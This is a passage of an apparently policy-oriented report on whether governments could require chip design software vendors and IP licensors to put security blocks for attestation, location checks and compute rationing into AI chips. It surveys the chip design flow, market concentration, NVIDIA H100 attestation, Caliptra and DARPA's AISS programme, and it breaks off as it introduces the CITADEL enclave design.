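# Using chip design software and IP vendors to put security blocks into AI chips

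## How is a chip designed, and what is an on-chip security block?

Engineers use electronic design automation (EDA) software to design a chip, check it and prepare it for manufacture. Three companies, Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, supply the tools for nearly every advanced chip. Most chips also contain circuits designed by other companies. A company such as Arm or Synopsys designs a circuit once and licenses it to many customers, who build it into their own products. The industry calls such a circuit an intellectual property (IP) block and the company that licenses it out an IP licensor.

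A security block is a circuit that identifies a chip, checks its firmware (the low-level software that runs the chip), reports its state or restricts its use. Researchers have proposed putting such blocks in AI chips so that governments can tell where the chips are and what their owners do with them. The usual plan is for chip designers such as NVIDIA to add the blocks, but governments may also be able to work through the designers' suppliers. If a few companies provide tools and parts for almost every AI chip, a government might reach all of those chips by placing an obligation on these companies. Nobody appears to have published a full plan for this. Whether it could work depends first on how a chip is made and what a security block needs from the rest of the chip.

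### From written description to factory files

*The EDA Primer* (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026) divides a chip project, such as building an AI accelerator for data centres, into thirteen stages, from planning to volume production. The engineers start with a block diagram showing how many matrix-multiplication engines the chip will have, how much on-chip memory, and what links to outside memory and to other chips. Then they write down what each block does, nearly always in a language called SystemVerilog, to produce the register-transfer level description, or RTL. The RTL looks like a computer program, but it describes hardware. It specifies which values move between which registers (small stores of bits) at each tick of the clock, and what arithmetic happens on the way.

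Wong and colleagues estimate that only about 20 to 30 per cent of the RTL in most modern systems-on-chip is new in-house work. The rest comes from the company's earlier designs and from IP blocks, such as processor cores from Arm, controllers for memory, USB and PCIe (the standard link between a processor and devices like accelerators) from Synopsys, and cryptographic circuits from smaller firms. Companies license these blocks because it is cheaper than developing their own. A company that wanted its own controller for the newest version of PCIe would need a dedicated team to build it and prove that it meets the standard. An IP licence costs a fraction of that, and the block arrives already verified. The estimate is for systems-on-chip in general, and the share may differ for an AI accelerator built around its designer's own arithmetic units.

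Next, the engineers test the RTL, which can take up to 70 per cent of the project's effort. Simulators feed the design millions of random but legal inputs. Formal tools prove that a property holds for every possible input, for example that only privileged software can reach a certain register. Once the results are good enough, the company freezes the RTL. Any functional change after that needs a change order and new verification, so a security block that arrives late takes far more work to add than one the architects planned for.

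Up to this point the chip design is text. Logic synthesis turns the text into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the connections between them. The synthesis tool picks the gates from a standard cell library, a catalogue of small pre-drawn circuits that comes from an IP vendor or from the foundry, the company that will manufacture the chip. The library for TSMC's N2 process contains tens of thousands of cells. A separate program, the equivalence checker, then proves that the netlist behaves exactly as the RTL does. Engineers repeat the proof after every later transformation because the tools can introduce errors. In any scheme where a tool adds a circuit of its own, the checker is likely to flag the addition unless the engineers have configured it to account for the change.

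Place and route gives every gate a position on the silicon and draws the wires. The tool needs the foundry's process design kit, a package of files with the shapes and delays of the cells, models of the transistors and thousands of geometric rules. Foundries share these kits only under non-disclosure agreements. EDA companies and IP licensors get them early so that their products are ready when ordinary customers start work. At this stage the tools also insert test circuits that no engineer wrote by hand. The best-known are scan chains, which link the chip's registers into long shift registers so that a test machine can load patterns and read back the results.

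Sign-off is the set of final checks on timing, power and layout. One check compares the layout with the netlist, and another tests the layout against the foundry's geometric rules, which fill more than 1,000 pages at advanced nodes. *EDA Market Primer* (Kundojjala, Patel and Wong, 2026) reports that foundries specify which software tools a customer must use before tape-out. This in effect imposes particular sign-off products on the whole industry.

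Tape-out is the delivery of the finished files to the foundry. The files describe the geometric shapes on every layer of the chip, and the foundry uses them to make its masks. The first chips typically come back after 8 to 12 weeks. Kundojjala and colleagues estimate that advanced chips take 12 to 24 months to go from RTL to tape-out. A new requirement on how engineers write the RTL would therefore show up in finished chips well over a year later. A requirement at sign-off would affect chips sooner, but it would apply to designs whose RTL the company froze months before.

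The table lists the main products that Wong and colleagues name at each stage.

| Stage | Result | Main design tools | What else goes in |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTL | Written description of the circuit | Synopsys VC SpyGlass (code checks) | IP blocks from Arm, Synopsys and others |
| Verification | Evidence that the RTL behaves as intended | Synopsys VCS, Cadence Xcelium, Siemens Questa | The customer's own tests |
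| Synthesis | Netlist of gates | Synopsys Design Compiler, Cadence Genus | Cell library from the foundry or an IP vendor |
| Place and route | Layout | Synopsys IC Compiler II, Cadence Innovus | The foundry's process design kit |
| Sign-off | Pass or fail | Synopsys PrimeTime and IC Validator, Cadence Tempus and Pegasus, Siemens Calibre | The foundry's design rules |
| Tape-out | Layout files in GDSII or OASIS format | None beyond the export | The foundry makes masks and wafers |

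### Design tools and IP blocks

A design tool takes in the customer's files and returns modified ones. The tool remains on the company's servers, and the finished chip contains only the customer's circuit, built from the foundry's cells. An IP block is a circuit that the customer merges with its own design, so it ships inside every chip made from that design. Fees can reflect this difference. A tool licence usually carries a recurring fee, whereas under Arm's Flexible Access programme the customer pays an annual fee and then a royalty on each chip once production starts.

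Synopsys sells both design software and IP blocks, so it can supply both to the same customer. Test insertion also makes the distinction between the two less clear, because the software adds circuits that stay in the chip.

One example of an IP block is a root of trust, a small security block that holds a chip's keys and checks the first code the chip runs. The chip's other security functions depend on it. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* specifies an open-source root of trust for data-centre chips, which Microsoft, AMD, Google and NVIDIA initiated, according to ABI Research. The consortium publishes both the RTL and the firmware free, and it intends chip makers to use them unmodified. Chip makers still have a good deal of work to do before the block protects anything. They have to fit it to the foundry's own IP, add physical countermeasures against attack, provide the analogue circuits, and handle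 testing and initialisation after manufacture.

### How a chip proves its identity and firmware

Suppose a hospital rents an NVIDIA H100, a data-centre AI chip, from a cloud company. Before it sends patient records, the hospital wants evidence that the chip is genuine and runs proper firmware. The H100 can provide this through attestation, a signed statement from a chip about its identity and firmware that an outside party can check. NVIDIA has not published a full specification of the process, but Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025) reconstructed it in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* from documents, patents, open-source driver code and their own experiments.

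The process uses pairs of keys. A private key makes signatures, and anyone can use the matching public key to check them but not to forge them. During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a unique identity key into the H100's fuses, tiny elements that can be set permanently at the factory. NVIDIA also issues a certificate, a signed statement that the matching public key belongs to a genuine NVIDIA device. Engineers use the term "key provisioning" for loading keys and identities in this way.

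The Caliptra specification shows how much a root of trust can depend on steps taken at the factory. The production line puts the chip into a manufacturing mode, and a random secret is written into the fuses, either from the chip's own random number generator or from outside equipment. The chip derives its identity keys from that secret and outputs a certificate request, which the chip maker's certificate authority signs. The private key never leaves the chip. CHIPS Alliance warns that someone with access to the line might load the same secret into several chips or insert their own certificate request, and it tells chip makers to analyse these threats for themselves. Delivering the RTL does not provision the keys or address these threats, and a root of trust without properly provisioned keys cannot prove anything to an outsider.

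When the H100 starts in its secure mode, it goes through secure boot. Code in read-only memory, which nobody can alter, runs first and checks the signature on the next piece of firmware. The boot continues only if the signature is NVIDIA's, and the chip checks later firmware in the same way before it runs. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, a company white paper by Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), explains that once firmware has loaded, hardware prevents any change to it until the next reset. Secure boot alone would not satisfy the hospital, because old firmware with a known flaw still carries a genuine signature, and an operator with access to the server can switch security settings off.

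Attestation deals with both problems. While it boots, the chip computes hashes of its firmware and settings. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the original. The chip also derives a second key pair for signing reports, and it uses its identity key to vouch for that pair. A program called the verifier, which in this example runs in the hospital's own protected area of the server, then carries out the steps that Gu and colleagues describe:

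1. The verifier collects five certificates. Two come from the chip itself, one for the reporting key and one for the identity key. The other three come from NVIDIA's driver and lead up to NVIDIA's root certificate. The verifier swaps that root certificate for a copy it already holds, in case someone has tampered with the driver.
2. It checks the signatures along the chain and asks an NVIDIA online service whether the company has revoked any of the certificates.
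3. It requests the attestation report, which contains 64 measurement records and identifies the versions of the driver and firmware. It checks the signature on the report.
4. It downloads the approved values for those versions from another NVIDIA service, checks that NVIDIA signed them, and compares them with the measurements in the report.

If everything matches, the hospital can let the chip start work. It now has good evidence that the chip is an authentic H100 running NVIDIA-approved firmware with the expected settings, but it doesn't know who owns the chip or which country it is in. It has also relied on NVIDIA for the certificates, the revocation service and the approved values. Even specialists don't know how parts of the mechanism work. For example, NVIDIA's patents and a company presentation describe different processors on the chip as producing the report, and Gu and colleagues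 could not establish which description is right.

In some designs, a root of trust also depends on other circuits on the chip to take the measurements it signs. Caliptra's list of threats includes a chip that sends it manipulated measurements, but gives no mitigation. If a designer connects the block carelessly or dishonestly, it could still produce valid signatures for false measurements. This is a serious weakness in a rule that requires only that the block be present.

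### Why governments want such functions

The H100's features protect a customer from a cloud company. Governments took an interest in the same technology because smugglers evade US restrictions on exports of advanced AI chips. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), an early proposal from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, called for a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The module would check that the chip had valid, up-to-date firmware and, where a government required one, a current operating licence. If either check failed, the module would stop the chip from working. The operating licence is a digital key that the manufacturer or a regulator renews from time to time, and it is separate from the export licence that permits a sale abroad.

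CNAS observed that AMD, Apple, Intel and NVIDIA already sold chips with many of the necessary features. NVIDIA has since extended device attestation to network adapters and switch chips. Inventing the features is therefore a small part of the problem. It is harder to get them into every relevant chip and make them withstand attacks by a determined owner.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), written after a workshop of hardware-security, machine-learning and policy researchers, describes the uses in more detail. Location checking is the simplest to picture. A server at a known place sends the chip a challenge over the internet, the chip signs a reply with its private key, and the server measures the delay. A signal takes time to travel, so a quick reply means the chip is near. Several servers can narrow down its position.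 The scheme fails if the owner can read the private key and copy it into a second chip, because the second chip could then answer from an approved country while the first works elsewhere. The Chip Security Act, introduced in the US Congress in 2025, covers location checks of this general kind.

Other uses need more from the hardware. States that agreed to limit large AI training runs would want proof that the other side was complying, and chips could provide signed counts of the computation they had done or of the chips they were connected to. An operating licence might allow a set amount of computation and then expire. To enforce such a licence, the chip needs a meter that the owner cannot reset, memory that keeps its contents when the power is off, and a way to slow or stop the processor. A compact block that only stores a key and signs messages could support identity and location checks,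 but to ration computation, the designer would also have to wire it into the parts of the chip that do the computing.

Chip security usually protects the chip's user, as in the hospital's case, but in all these export control uses the user may be the attacker, with the chip in its own building and years to work on it. NVIDIA's white paper puts sophisticated physical attacks out of scope, and Caliptra's threat model excludes attacks that open the chip's package. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to 4 years of technical work to reach adequate security. O'Gara and colleagues regard how well existing components would resist a hostile owner as an open research question.

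They also point out that major design changes can take years to reach production, while the stock of chips without the new functions grows. This counts against any route through chip design, and it is why they favour mechanisms that use existing features or that owners can retrofit. But they note that Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI have started their own chip projects, so an arrangement with NVIDIA alone would cover a shrinking part of the field. This is the best argument for looking at the tool and IP suppliers, since new chip designers also need these suppliers.

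### Three forms the idea could take

The design software could insert the security block. An engineer would run synthesis or test insertion much as now, and the software would add a root of trust to the netlist along with the scan chains. Scan chains are a precedent, but a modest one, because they follow a regular pattern and do not need secret keys, their own firmware or any control over how the chip boots.

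Alternatively, the IP licensor could bundle the root of trust with a processor core or a PCIe controller, possibly with no option to leave it out. The licensor already supplies circuits, and it could design the root of trust and the rest of the package to work together. This method would reach only chips whose designers license that package.

Sign-off software could also reject a design that lacks an approved root of trust, checking for one in the same run that checks whether wires are too close together. The designer would choose which approved block to use and would have to integrate it. Foundries already refuse layouts that fail their rules, so this step would be familiar. But unlike wire spacing, a root of trust can't be fully checked from the layout, because the keys that make it useful are added only after the foundry has made the chip.

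## How much do AI chip designers depend on a few tool and IP suppliers?

A government could use these methods only if chip designers could not easily do without the suppliers. Designers depend heavily on design tools, because a few products dominate steps that every advanced chip goes through and engineers can't switch products halfway through a project. They depend less on IP licensors, especially for the parts of an AI accelerator that do the computing.

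### The tool vendors' size and market shares

Synopsys (2026) reported revenue of $2.477 billion for the three months to July 2026, up from $1.740 billion a year earlier, and expects about $9.7 billion for its full financial year. Much of the increase comes from its purchase of Ansys, a maker of engineering simulation software, which should contribute $2.98 billion of the year's total. Cadence is smaller, with revenue of $1.633 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and a forecast of about $6.4 billion for the year (Design & Reuse, *Cadence Reports Third Quarter 2026 Financial Results*). Siemens does not report separate revenue for its design software business, which makes up less than 5 per cent of the group's revenue. Kundojjala and colleagues estimate the business's 2025 revenue at $2.2 billion to $2.5 billion.

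They estimate the three companies' combined revenue in 2025 at about $16 billion out of an $18 billion market, a share of over 85 per cent. That figure is broad, as it includes IP blocks, simulation software and hardware for testing designs. The share also depends on how the market is measured. The industry's trade association counts $5.75 billion in revenue for the first quarter of 2026, and $5.1 billion for the same quarter of 2025, in SEMI's *ESD Alliance Reports Electronic System Design Industry Posts $5.7 Billion in Revenue* (2026). On that base, the three companies' share is closer to three-quarters. Most of the difference between the two market totals probably comes from Arm and other IP licensors, since IP is the largest category in the ESD Alliance survey, at 41 per cent of revenue.

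Market shares for individual tools are a better measure of suppliers' leverage than revenue totals, because a chip has to pass through every step. The table gives estimates from Kundojjala and colleagues. Emulation means running a chip design on special hardware before the chip is manufactured.

| Step | Leading product | Estimated share | Main rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthesis | Synopsys Design Compiler | 84–85% | Cadence Genus |
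| Simulation | Synopsys VCS | 45–50% | Cadence Xcelium (40–45%) |
| Emulation | Cadence Palladium | 55–60% | Synopsys ZeBu (35–40%) |
| Timing sign-off | Synopsys PrimeTime | Over 90% | Cadence Tempus |
| Layout checking | Siemens Calibre | Over 85% | Synopsys IC Validator, Cadence Pegasus |

Kundojjala and colleagues find that suppliers' market shares have barely changed in a decade for manufacturing processes of 7 nanometres and below, which include those used for current AI chips. The exception is place and route, where Cadence gained 10 to 15 percentage points on Synopsys between 2015 and 2020.

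The vendors make larger claims about themselves. Synopsys told investors in 2019 that it had a 100 per cent market share at 12 nanometres and below, and Cadence said in 2022 that all of the top 20 semiconductor companies used its digital design software. Both statements can be true, because large companies buy from both vendors and a vendor can count any chip designed with at least one of its tools. Synopsys made a more informative claim in 2023, that roughly two-thirds of 3-nanometre designs used its flow (its chain of tools) exclusively. "Exclusively" presumably refers to the tools from synthesis to timing sign-off, because the claim can't cover layout checking if Calibre really has over 85 per cent of that step.

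### What keeps customers in place

Switching tools is hard partly because the design steps run in sequence. An engineering team that replaces its synthesis tool has to repeat place and route, sign-off and layout checking. Emulation makes switching harder still, because customers' test programs for the Palladium emulator can run to millions of lines and customers depreciate the machines over five to seven years.

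Mergers give some idea of how long it takes to switch vendors. When two chip companies with different vendors combine, the buyer usually moves everyone to its own vendor and lets the other contract expire. Kundojjala and colleagues report that this takes two to three years, because teams can't change tools mid-project. These customers are well funded and have already decided to move, and foundries have already approved their new vendor.

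That approval is hard to get. Foundries begin working with the tool vendors on a new process about 24 months before production starts. TSMC, Samsung and Intel all require a layout to pass Calibre's checks before tape-out. A rival with an equally good checker would still need each foundry to accept its results, so the foundries can influence how long Siemens keeps its position.

Contracts add to the technical barriers. The 50 to 100 largest customers buy multi-year agreements that bundle 20 or more tools. The secondary tools in a bundle often cost nothing extra, so the customer has little reason to test a competitor's version. The vendor also collects data on how much each engineer uses each tool and knows which tools the customer could not give up.

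Synopsys had a backlog of $11.4 billion at the end of its 2025 financial year, according to Kundojjala and colleagues. Backlog is the value of contracted work that a company has yet to deliver. According to Synopsys' annual report, as reproduced on edgar.tools, about 45 per cent of the backlog, excluding flexible spending commitments, is due within 12 months and most of the rest over the following three years. Cadence had a backlog of $8.2 billion in the autumn of 2026, with $4.2 billion due within a year.

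Long contracts keep customers with their suppliers, but they could also delay a government's security requirement. If the requirement applied only to new tool licences, some customers might not meet it for three or four years. To move faster, a government would have to override existing agreements.

The form of the tool licence also affects how much designers depend on their suppliers. Until the mid-2000s, customers typically bought a perpetual licence and paid 15 to 20 per cent of its price each year for updates. They could stop paying and keep using the old version, as many did in downturns. Over the following decade the vendors moved to time-limited licences. The annual fee now includes updates, and a customer that stops paying loses access to the software. Synopsys and Cadence earn 70 to 83 per cent of their revenue from time-limited and subscription arrangements.

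This dependence gives a vendor two kinds of power that a government could use. The vendor can add a function to its software and expect customers to receive it in an ordinary update. It can also refuse to renew a tool licence while a chip is half finished, which would leave the designer with no quick way to complete the chip.

The vendors already use their position to raise prices. Contracts commonly include increases of 3 to 7 per cent a year, and a $10 million agreement from 2020 renews at $12 million to $14 million for the same number of engineers. Even so, vendors keep over 95 per cent of their core tool customers and over 99 per cent of their sign-off customers each year.

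This is good evidence that customers will pay more rather than leave, but weaker evidence that they would accept an unwanted circuit in their chips. A price rise adds little to the cost of an AI chip, whereas a compulsory security block could delay the design and put off foreign buyers. The market shares above all come from a period when designers had no such reason to look for alternatives.

### Who supplies the IP blocks

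The most widely used figures for IP come from IPnest, a small research firm. *Design IP Market Increased by All-time-high*, by its founder (Esteve, 2025), estimates that the market grew 20 per cent in 2024 to $8.5 billion. Arm had 44 per cent of the market and Synopsys 23 per cent. Together with Cadence and Alphawave, a British specialist in high-speed connections, they held 75 per cent.

These are estimates, and many vendors keep their detailed results secret. The firm also sells its reports to the companies it ranks. In *SemiWiki Acquires IPnest!* (Nenni, 2026), Esteve lists the three big tool vendors as customers, along with TSMC, Intel, Amazon, Google and Facebook.

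IPnest does not seem to have published its 2025 market shares. Global Market Insights (2026), a market research company, estimates the 2025 market at $9.45 billion, with Arm holding more than 40 per cent and the top five companies 71 per cent. Its list of leading companies differs from IPnest's, so comparing the two would not show whether concentration has risen or fallen.

Arm has probably gained share since IPnest's last ranking. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *EDA And IP Numbers Up Again, But Numbers Are More Nuanced*, the IP companies that report to the trade association's survey grew by only 3 per cent over the four quarters to the end of 2025, while those that don't report, mainly Arm, grew by 25 to 26 per cent. Synopsys's IP revenue for the first nine months of its 2026 financial year fell slightly from the same period a year earlier, to $1.335 billion. Cadence's IP revenue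 rose by 24 per cent in its latest quarter.

However, Arm's 44 per cent is misleading for AI chips. Esteve describes mobile devices as Arm's preferred market. Synopsys, Cadence and Alphawave target high-performance computing with interface IP, meaning blocks for PCIe, Ethernet, links between chips, and memory. Esteve values the interface IP market at $2.5 billion in 2025, ten times its size in 2009 but far smaller than the IP market as a whole.

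Arm's total also includes royalties on chips designed years ago. Licence fees should follow new design work more closely, and by IPnest's count Synopsys received 32 per cent of them in 2024, slightly more than Arm's 30 per cent.

Recent sales have further separated the suppliers' roles. Synopsys has sold its processor IP business but keeps its interface blocks, memories, cell libraries and security IP. Kundojjala and colleagues report that the buyer was to be the foundry GlobalFoundries. Cadence completed its purchase of Arm's Artisan IP business in 2025, according to the trade magazine PCD&F. A government that wanted a root of trust bundled with processor cores would mostly deal with Arm. For one bundled with a PCIe or memory controller, it would need Synopsys, Cadence and their smaller competitors.

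### What AI chip designers buy and what they make

Kundojjala and colleagues note that the cloud and internet companies' own AI chips, such as Google's TPU, Amazon's Trainium, Microsoft's Maia and Meta's MTIA, each need a full set of design tools for advanced manufacturing. The vendors behind each chip are harder to identify. Synopsys said in 2025 that a US cloud company had used only Synopsys's design flow for a 2-nanometre test chip. Cadence has announced that a major cloud company used its full set of digital tools on an AI chip, the first that the customer had taken through the whole design process itself. Neither vendor named its customer. NVIDIA works with both vendors, and AMD is a Synopsys customer, according to Ynet News' *Nvidia invests $2 billion in Synopsys*.

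Public information about IP blocks is patchier still. For example, there appears to be no public record of whether NVIDIA licensed the PCIe and memory circuits in its H100 AI chip or designed them itself. NVIDIA did design the H100's arithmetic units and NVLink, the connection between its AI chips. It also matters which part of a system an IP licensor supplies. Grace, the general-purpose processor that NVIDIA pairs with some of its AI chips, uses Arm's Neoverse V2 cores. If Arm bundled a root of trust with its Neoverse cores, Grace would get one, but the H100, which does the AI computation, would not. The H100 can also work beside an Intel or AMD processor instead of Grace.

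Interface IP looks more promising, because every accelerator has to exchange data with memory and with other chips. But a company with enough engineers can develop these circuits itself, and the large cloud companies increasingly ask Synopsys for custom blocks instead of its standard ones. A custom block might still contain a root of trust, but the customer would have more say over its design, and a rule that covered only the licensor's standard catalogue would not apply to it.

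Design houses such as Broadcom, Marvell, Alchip and GUC turn other companies' chip plans into finished designs, and they hold the tool licences on their clients' behalf. Kundojjala and colleagues estimate that Broadcom's custom chip group spends $200 million to $500 million a year on tools, IP and emulation hardware. A condition in one of these tool licences would bind the design house, while the cloud company that will own and use the chip might not sign any agreement. This could make enforcement easier because a few design houses handle many chips, but the government would need to decide who is responsible if the security block is missing.

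### Would an order to one vendor be enough?

Siemens looks like the obvious choice if only one company is to receive an order. Its Calibre tool has most of the market in layout checking, and three leading foundries require it. If Siemens changed Calibre to reject designs without an approved root of trust, a designer could not avoid the rule by buying a different synthesis tool.

But Siemens owes this position to the foundries. Synopsys and Cadence both sell layout checkers, and a foundry could accept one of them if its customers complained. An order to Siemens alone would probably work only for a while, unless the foundries also had to cooperate.

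An order to Synopsys alone would be weaker. Design Compiler's share of synthesis is just as high, but Cadence sells a complete alternative and counted 16 new customers for its full digital and sign-off flow in the third quarter of 2026. The order would give Synopsys' customers a reason to switch to Cadence, in effect moving business from one American company to another. The two vendors split the market in simulation and emulation, so an order to only one of them would miss a large part of that market from the start.

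Binding all three vendors would make more sense. No other vendor has more than 5 per cent of any core tool category, so a government would need only two more orders to prevent the most obvious way of avoiding the rule, which is switching to another major vendor. All three orders would have to take effect at the same time, since a delay of even a year would let customers sign new multi-year agreements with whichever vendor was still exempt.

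Customers change IP suppliers more readily than tool suppliers. They choose IP afresh for each chip and each process, and they don't have to rebuild their whole design flow to use a different PCIe controller. When Intel introduced its 18A manufacturing process, Synopsys did not have suitable IP blocks ready in time, and Kundojjala and colleagues report that early orders went to Cadence instead. A rule for interface IP would have to cover at least Synopsys, Cadence, Alphawave and Rambus, and would still miss the many smaller licensors and anything that designers make in-house.

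### Can large customers push back?

Large customers already get discounts. A company announces that it is evaluating a competitor's tools, its current supplier offers 15 to 25 per cent off, and the company accepts without finishing the evaluation. Kundojjala and colleagues regard most evaluations as bargaining of this kind. Customers evidently have some power over the price, but they rarely want to switch suppliers.

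No single customer dominates the vendors' sales. Cadence had no customer that accounted for 10 per cent or more of its revenue in 2023, 2024 or 2025. Synopsys had no such customer in 2025, for the first time in its history, largely because Ansys had increased its total revenue. Intel had accounted for 12.6 per cent the year before. But one large customer can still hurt a vendor's results. In 2025 Synopsys blamed part of the weakness in its IP business on reduced activity at a major customer, which press reports widely identified as Intel. Synopsys also lists its dependence on a relatively small number of large customers as a business risk.

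NVIDIA is unusual because it is now also a Synopsys shareholder. On 1 December 2025 it bought 4,821,717 Synopsys shares at $414.79 each, for $2 billion in cash, according to Synopsys' *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2025). That is about 2.5 per cent of the shares outstanding in July 2026. The filing does not mention a board seat or special voting rights. Synopsys did not attach the purchase agreement, so there may be undisclosed terms, but a holding of this size would not normally let NVIDIA control the company's decisions.

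The commercial ties may matter more. Synopsys and NVIDIA announced a multi-year partnership to run Synopsys' software, including its chip design and layout checking products, on NVIDIA hardware, to develop AI agents for chip design, and to market products together (Synopsys, 2025). The partnership is not exclusive, and each company continues to work with the other's competitors. Still, NVIDIA is a customer of Synopsys, an investor in it, and a supplier of the technology that Synopsys' newer products run on.

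These ties would give Synopsys good reasons not to voluntarily impose a security block that NVIDIA opposed. If the government legally required the block, a large customer couldn't avoid it by threatening to spend less with Synopsys, and would have to take its objections to the government. Synopsys would still have a conflict of interest if the rule relied on its software to decide whether NVIDIA's designs complied, so a government would have reason to want someone else to check the results.

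## Can design software add a security block, or reject a design that lacks one?

Design software already adds circuits that no engineer drew, and it could probably add a security block the same way. Making the block useful is harder, because it has to connect to circuits whose purpose the software has no information about. Similarly, sign-off software could find an approved block in a finished design fairly easily, but it would have trouble showing that the block controls the chip.

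### How tools insert test circuits and monitors

Scan chains are the most common example of automatic insertion. A chip keeps its working data in flip-flops, circuits that each store one bit, and most of them sit deep inside the design where a factory's test machine can't reach them. During synthesis or just after it, the engineer runs a test-insertion tool such as Synopsys TestMAX, which works roughly as follows:

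1. The tool checks that the test machine will be able to control the clock and reset of every flip-flop, and lists any that break this rule.
2. It swaps each ordinary flip-flop for a version with a small switch at the input. In normal operation the flip-flop takes its value from the chip's logic, and in test mode it takes the value of its neighbour.
3. It links the flip-flops into chains and connects the ends to the chip's pins, usually through compression circuits so that a few pins can serve many chains.
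4. It generates test patterns and works out what a healthy chip should return for each one.

The engineer still has to name the clocks and resets, choose the pins and the number of chains, provide a signal that switches the chip into test mode, and list any flip-flops the tool should leave alone. This is much less work than designing the chains by hand. The tool can do the rest because the work doesn't depend on what the chip is for. The tool treats every flip-flop alike, and a chain works if the bits that go in at one end come out at the other.

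On-chip monitors require more input from the engineer. These circuits measure the traffic on a chip's internal connections, or its temperature and voltage, and report anything unusual. Software can place a monitor and wire it up, but the engineer has to decide which connections it should cover, what counts as unusual and where the reports go.

A root of trust needs even more, because it has to control how the chip boots. A tool could make the necessary connections if the engineer described the chip's boot sequence and reset signals in a standard form, but it couldn't reliably deduce them from a netlist.

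Automatic insertion also causes problems inside the tool chain. Cron and Wang (2020), in *How Does EDA Form the Basis for Designing Secure Systems?*, describe several from their work at Synopsys. Synthesis software simplifies a design, so it may remove security circuits that an earlier tool added. Each later tool needs to recognise and preserve the inserted circuits, and the equivalence checker has to allow for them.

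Scan chains are a security risk because they give access to every flip-flop in the design. Cron and Wang note that compression circuits make the data harder to interpret but don't stop a determined attacker. The risk is particularly serious for a block that limits how much computation the chip's owner can do, because an owner who got into test mode might write a new number into the block's counter. To prevent this, either the design tool would have to keep the block out of the scan chains, which makes factory testing harder, or the chip maker would have to lock test mode permanently before shipping.

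The two engineers also wanted the software to add some security structures without showing the designer how they work. A government might like this because designers can't easily remove a circuit they can't identify. But chip companies check their netlists and would find the unexplained gates. Few would knowingly sell a chip with a circuit they weren't allowed to inspect, and their customers would have even less reason to accept such a chip.

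### DARPA's attempt to automate chip security

The largest public effort to build security into design tools is Automatic Implementation of Secure Silicon (AISS), a programme of the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). Serge Leef, who ran it, said in a DARPA announcement (2019) that a modern chip could take six to nine months to design, and twice as long if it had to be secure. Large chip companies had staff to add security by hand, but smaller ones mostly left it out. Leef wanted to cut the time needed to turn a chip's architecture into secure RTL from one year to one week.

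DARPA's *AISS*, the programme's web page, describes a chip with two partitions that the software would generate and join together. One does the chip's main job and the other contains the security features. The programme covers four kinds of attack:

- Side-channel attacks work out secrets from signs such as a chip's power use.
- Reverse engineering recovers the design from the chip or its files.
- Supply-chain attacks include cloning, counterfeiting and making more chips than the customer ordered.
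- Malicious hardware, or a hardware Trojan, is a harmful circuit that someone hides in the design.

DARPA (2020) announced two teams that May. Synopsys led one, with Arm, Boeing, the chip-monitoring company UltraSoC, the University of Florida, Texas A&M University and the University of California, San Diego. Northrop Grumman led the other, with IBM, the University of Arkansas and the University of Florida. The University of Maryland was also to receive $4.96 million for programme work. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Six companies and five universities pursue built-in trusted cyber security* gives a 48-month schedule, with phases of 15, 18 and 15 months. According to Cron and Wang, the first phase would assemble a security system, the second would add some automation, and the third would optimise the result.

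Synopsys (2020) said that it would build the design flow around TestMAX, its existing test-insertion product, and supply security IP from its own catalogue. Borza (2020), in *Securing Chipset Design in DARPA's AISS Program*, explains that this IP would provide the root of trust. The software would only have to configure a ready-made block and connect it to the rest of the chip. A government that chose the tool route would therefore still need somebody to design and maintain the block.

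According to Goodenough's *Arm Research Selected for DARPA Secure Silicon Program*, Arm would provide a secure reference platform that others could extend, a standard process for building and verifying chips based on it, and a system for managing finished devices through attestation. Northrop Grumman and IBM worked on another part of device management, a cloud service to hold each chip's keys, certificates and tracking data. Both teams evidently expected a security block to need support from outside the chip for as long as the chip was in use.

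The presentation *NDIA Electronics Division Meeting with Serge Leef* (Leef, 2021) shows how an engineer might use the finished software to design a controller for a car's doors and windows. The engineer picks an automotive platform and sets goals for performance, size, power and security, with separate scores for the four kinds of attack. The software then searches potentially billions of possible designs and offers the best ones. It can choose a security engine based on an Arm, Synopsys ARC or RISC-V processor to serve as the root of trust.

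For this search to work, the software needs a number for how secure each design is. Cron and Wang considered this difficult because security has no unit of measurement like watts for power or hertz for speed. A government rule could avoid the problem by naming the required block, so that the software would only have to fit it in. But AISS is weak evidence of how designers would react to such a rule, because it let them decide how much security was worth adding. It was also meant to protect chips from thieves and counterfeiters, whereas a block required by export controls would restrict the chip's owner.

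The four-year AISS programme should have ended in about 2024, but there appears to be no public account of what the teams delivered, or of a commercial chip designed with the complete system. *Advancing IC Design and Test Automation* (Land, 2022), an interview with Synopsys's chief security officer, describes features that were still planned, including checks on the design at every stage and chips that don't fully work until someone supplies an unlocking key. Arm hoped to use the research in its Corstone and CryptoIsland products, and Borza expected it to influence the security in Synopsys products over the following five to 15 years. Some of the research may be in use under other names, or in unpublicised defence projects.

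The other evidence suggests that secure design remained a specialist job. Koblah, Acharya and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey and Perspective on Artificial Intelligence for Security-Aware Electronic Design Automation*, wrote that area, power and delay still largely determined what design tools did. They expected software to insert countermeasures automatically eventually. Most of them worked at the University of Florida, which belonged to both AISS teams, so they probably knew of the programme's early work. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Secure Edge* (2025) describes a $7.8 million project that gives the company Idaho Scientific three years to develop a security-hardened processor. Three years is a long time if the hardest parts of secure design are now automatic, though this isn't a direct test of AISS, whose one-week goal stopped at the RTL.

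### A security enclave that software can generate

One public design gives a better idea of what automatic insertion could achieve. *Security Enclave Architecture for Heterogeneous Security Primitives for Supply-Chain Attacks* (Raj, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) presents CITADEL, a security enclave, which is a separate area of the chip with its own processor and memory. The University of Florida researchers took their list of threats partly from AISS.

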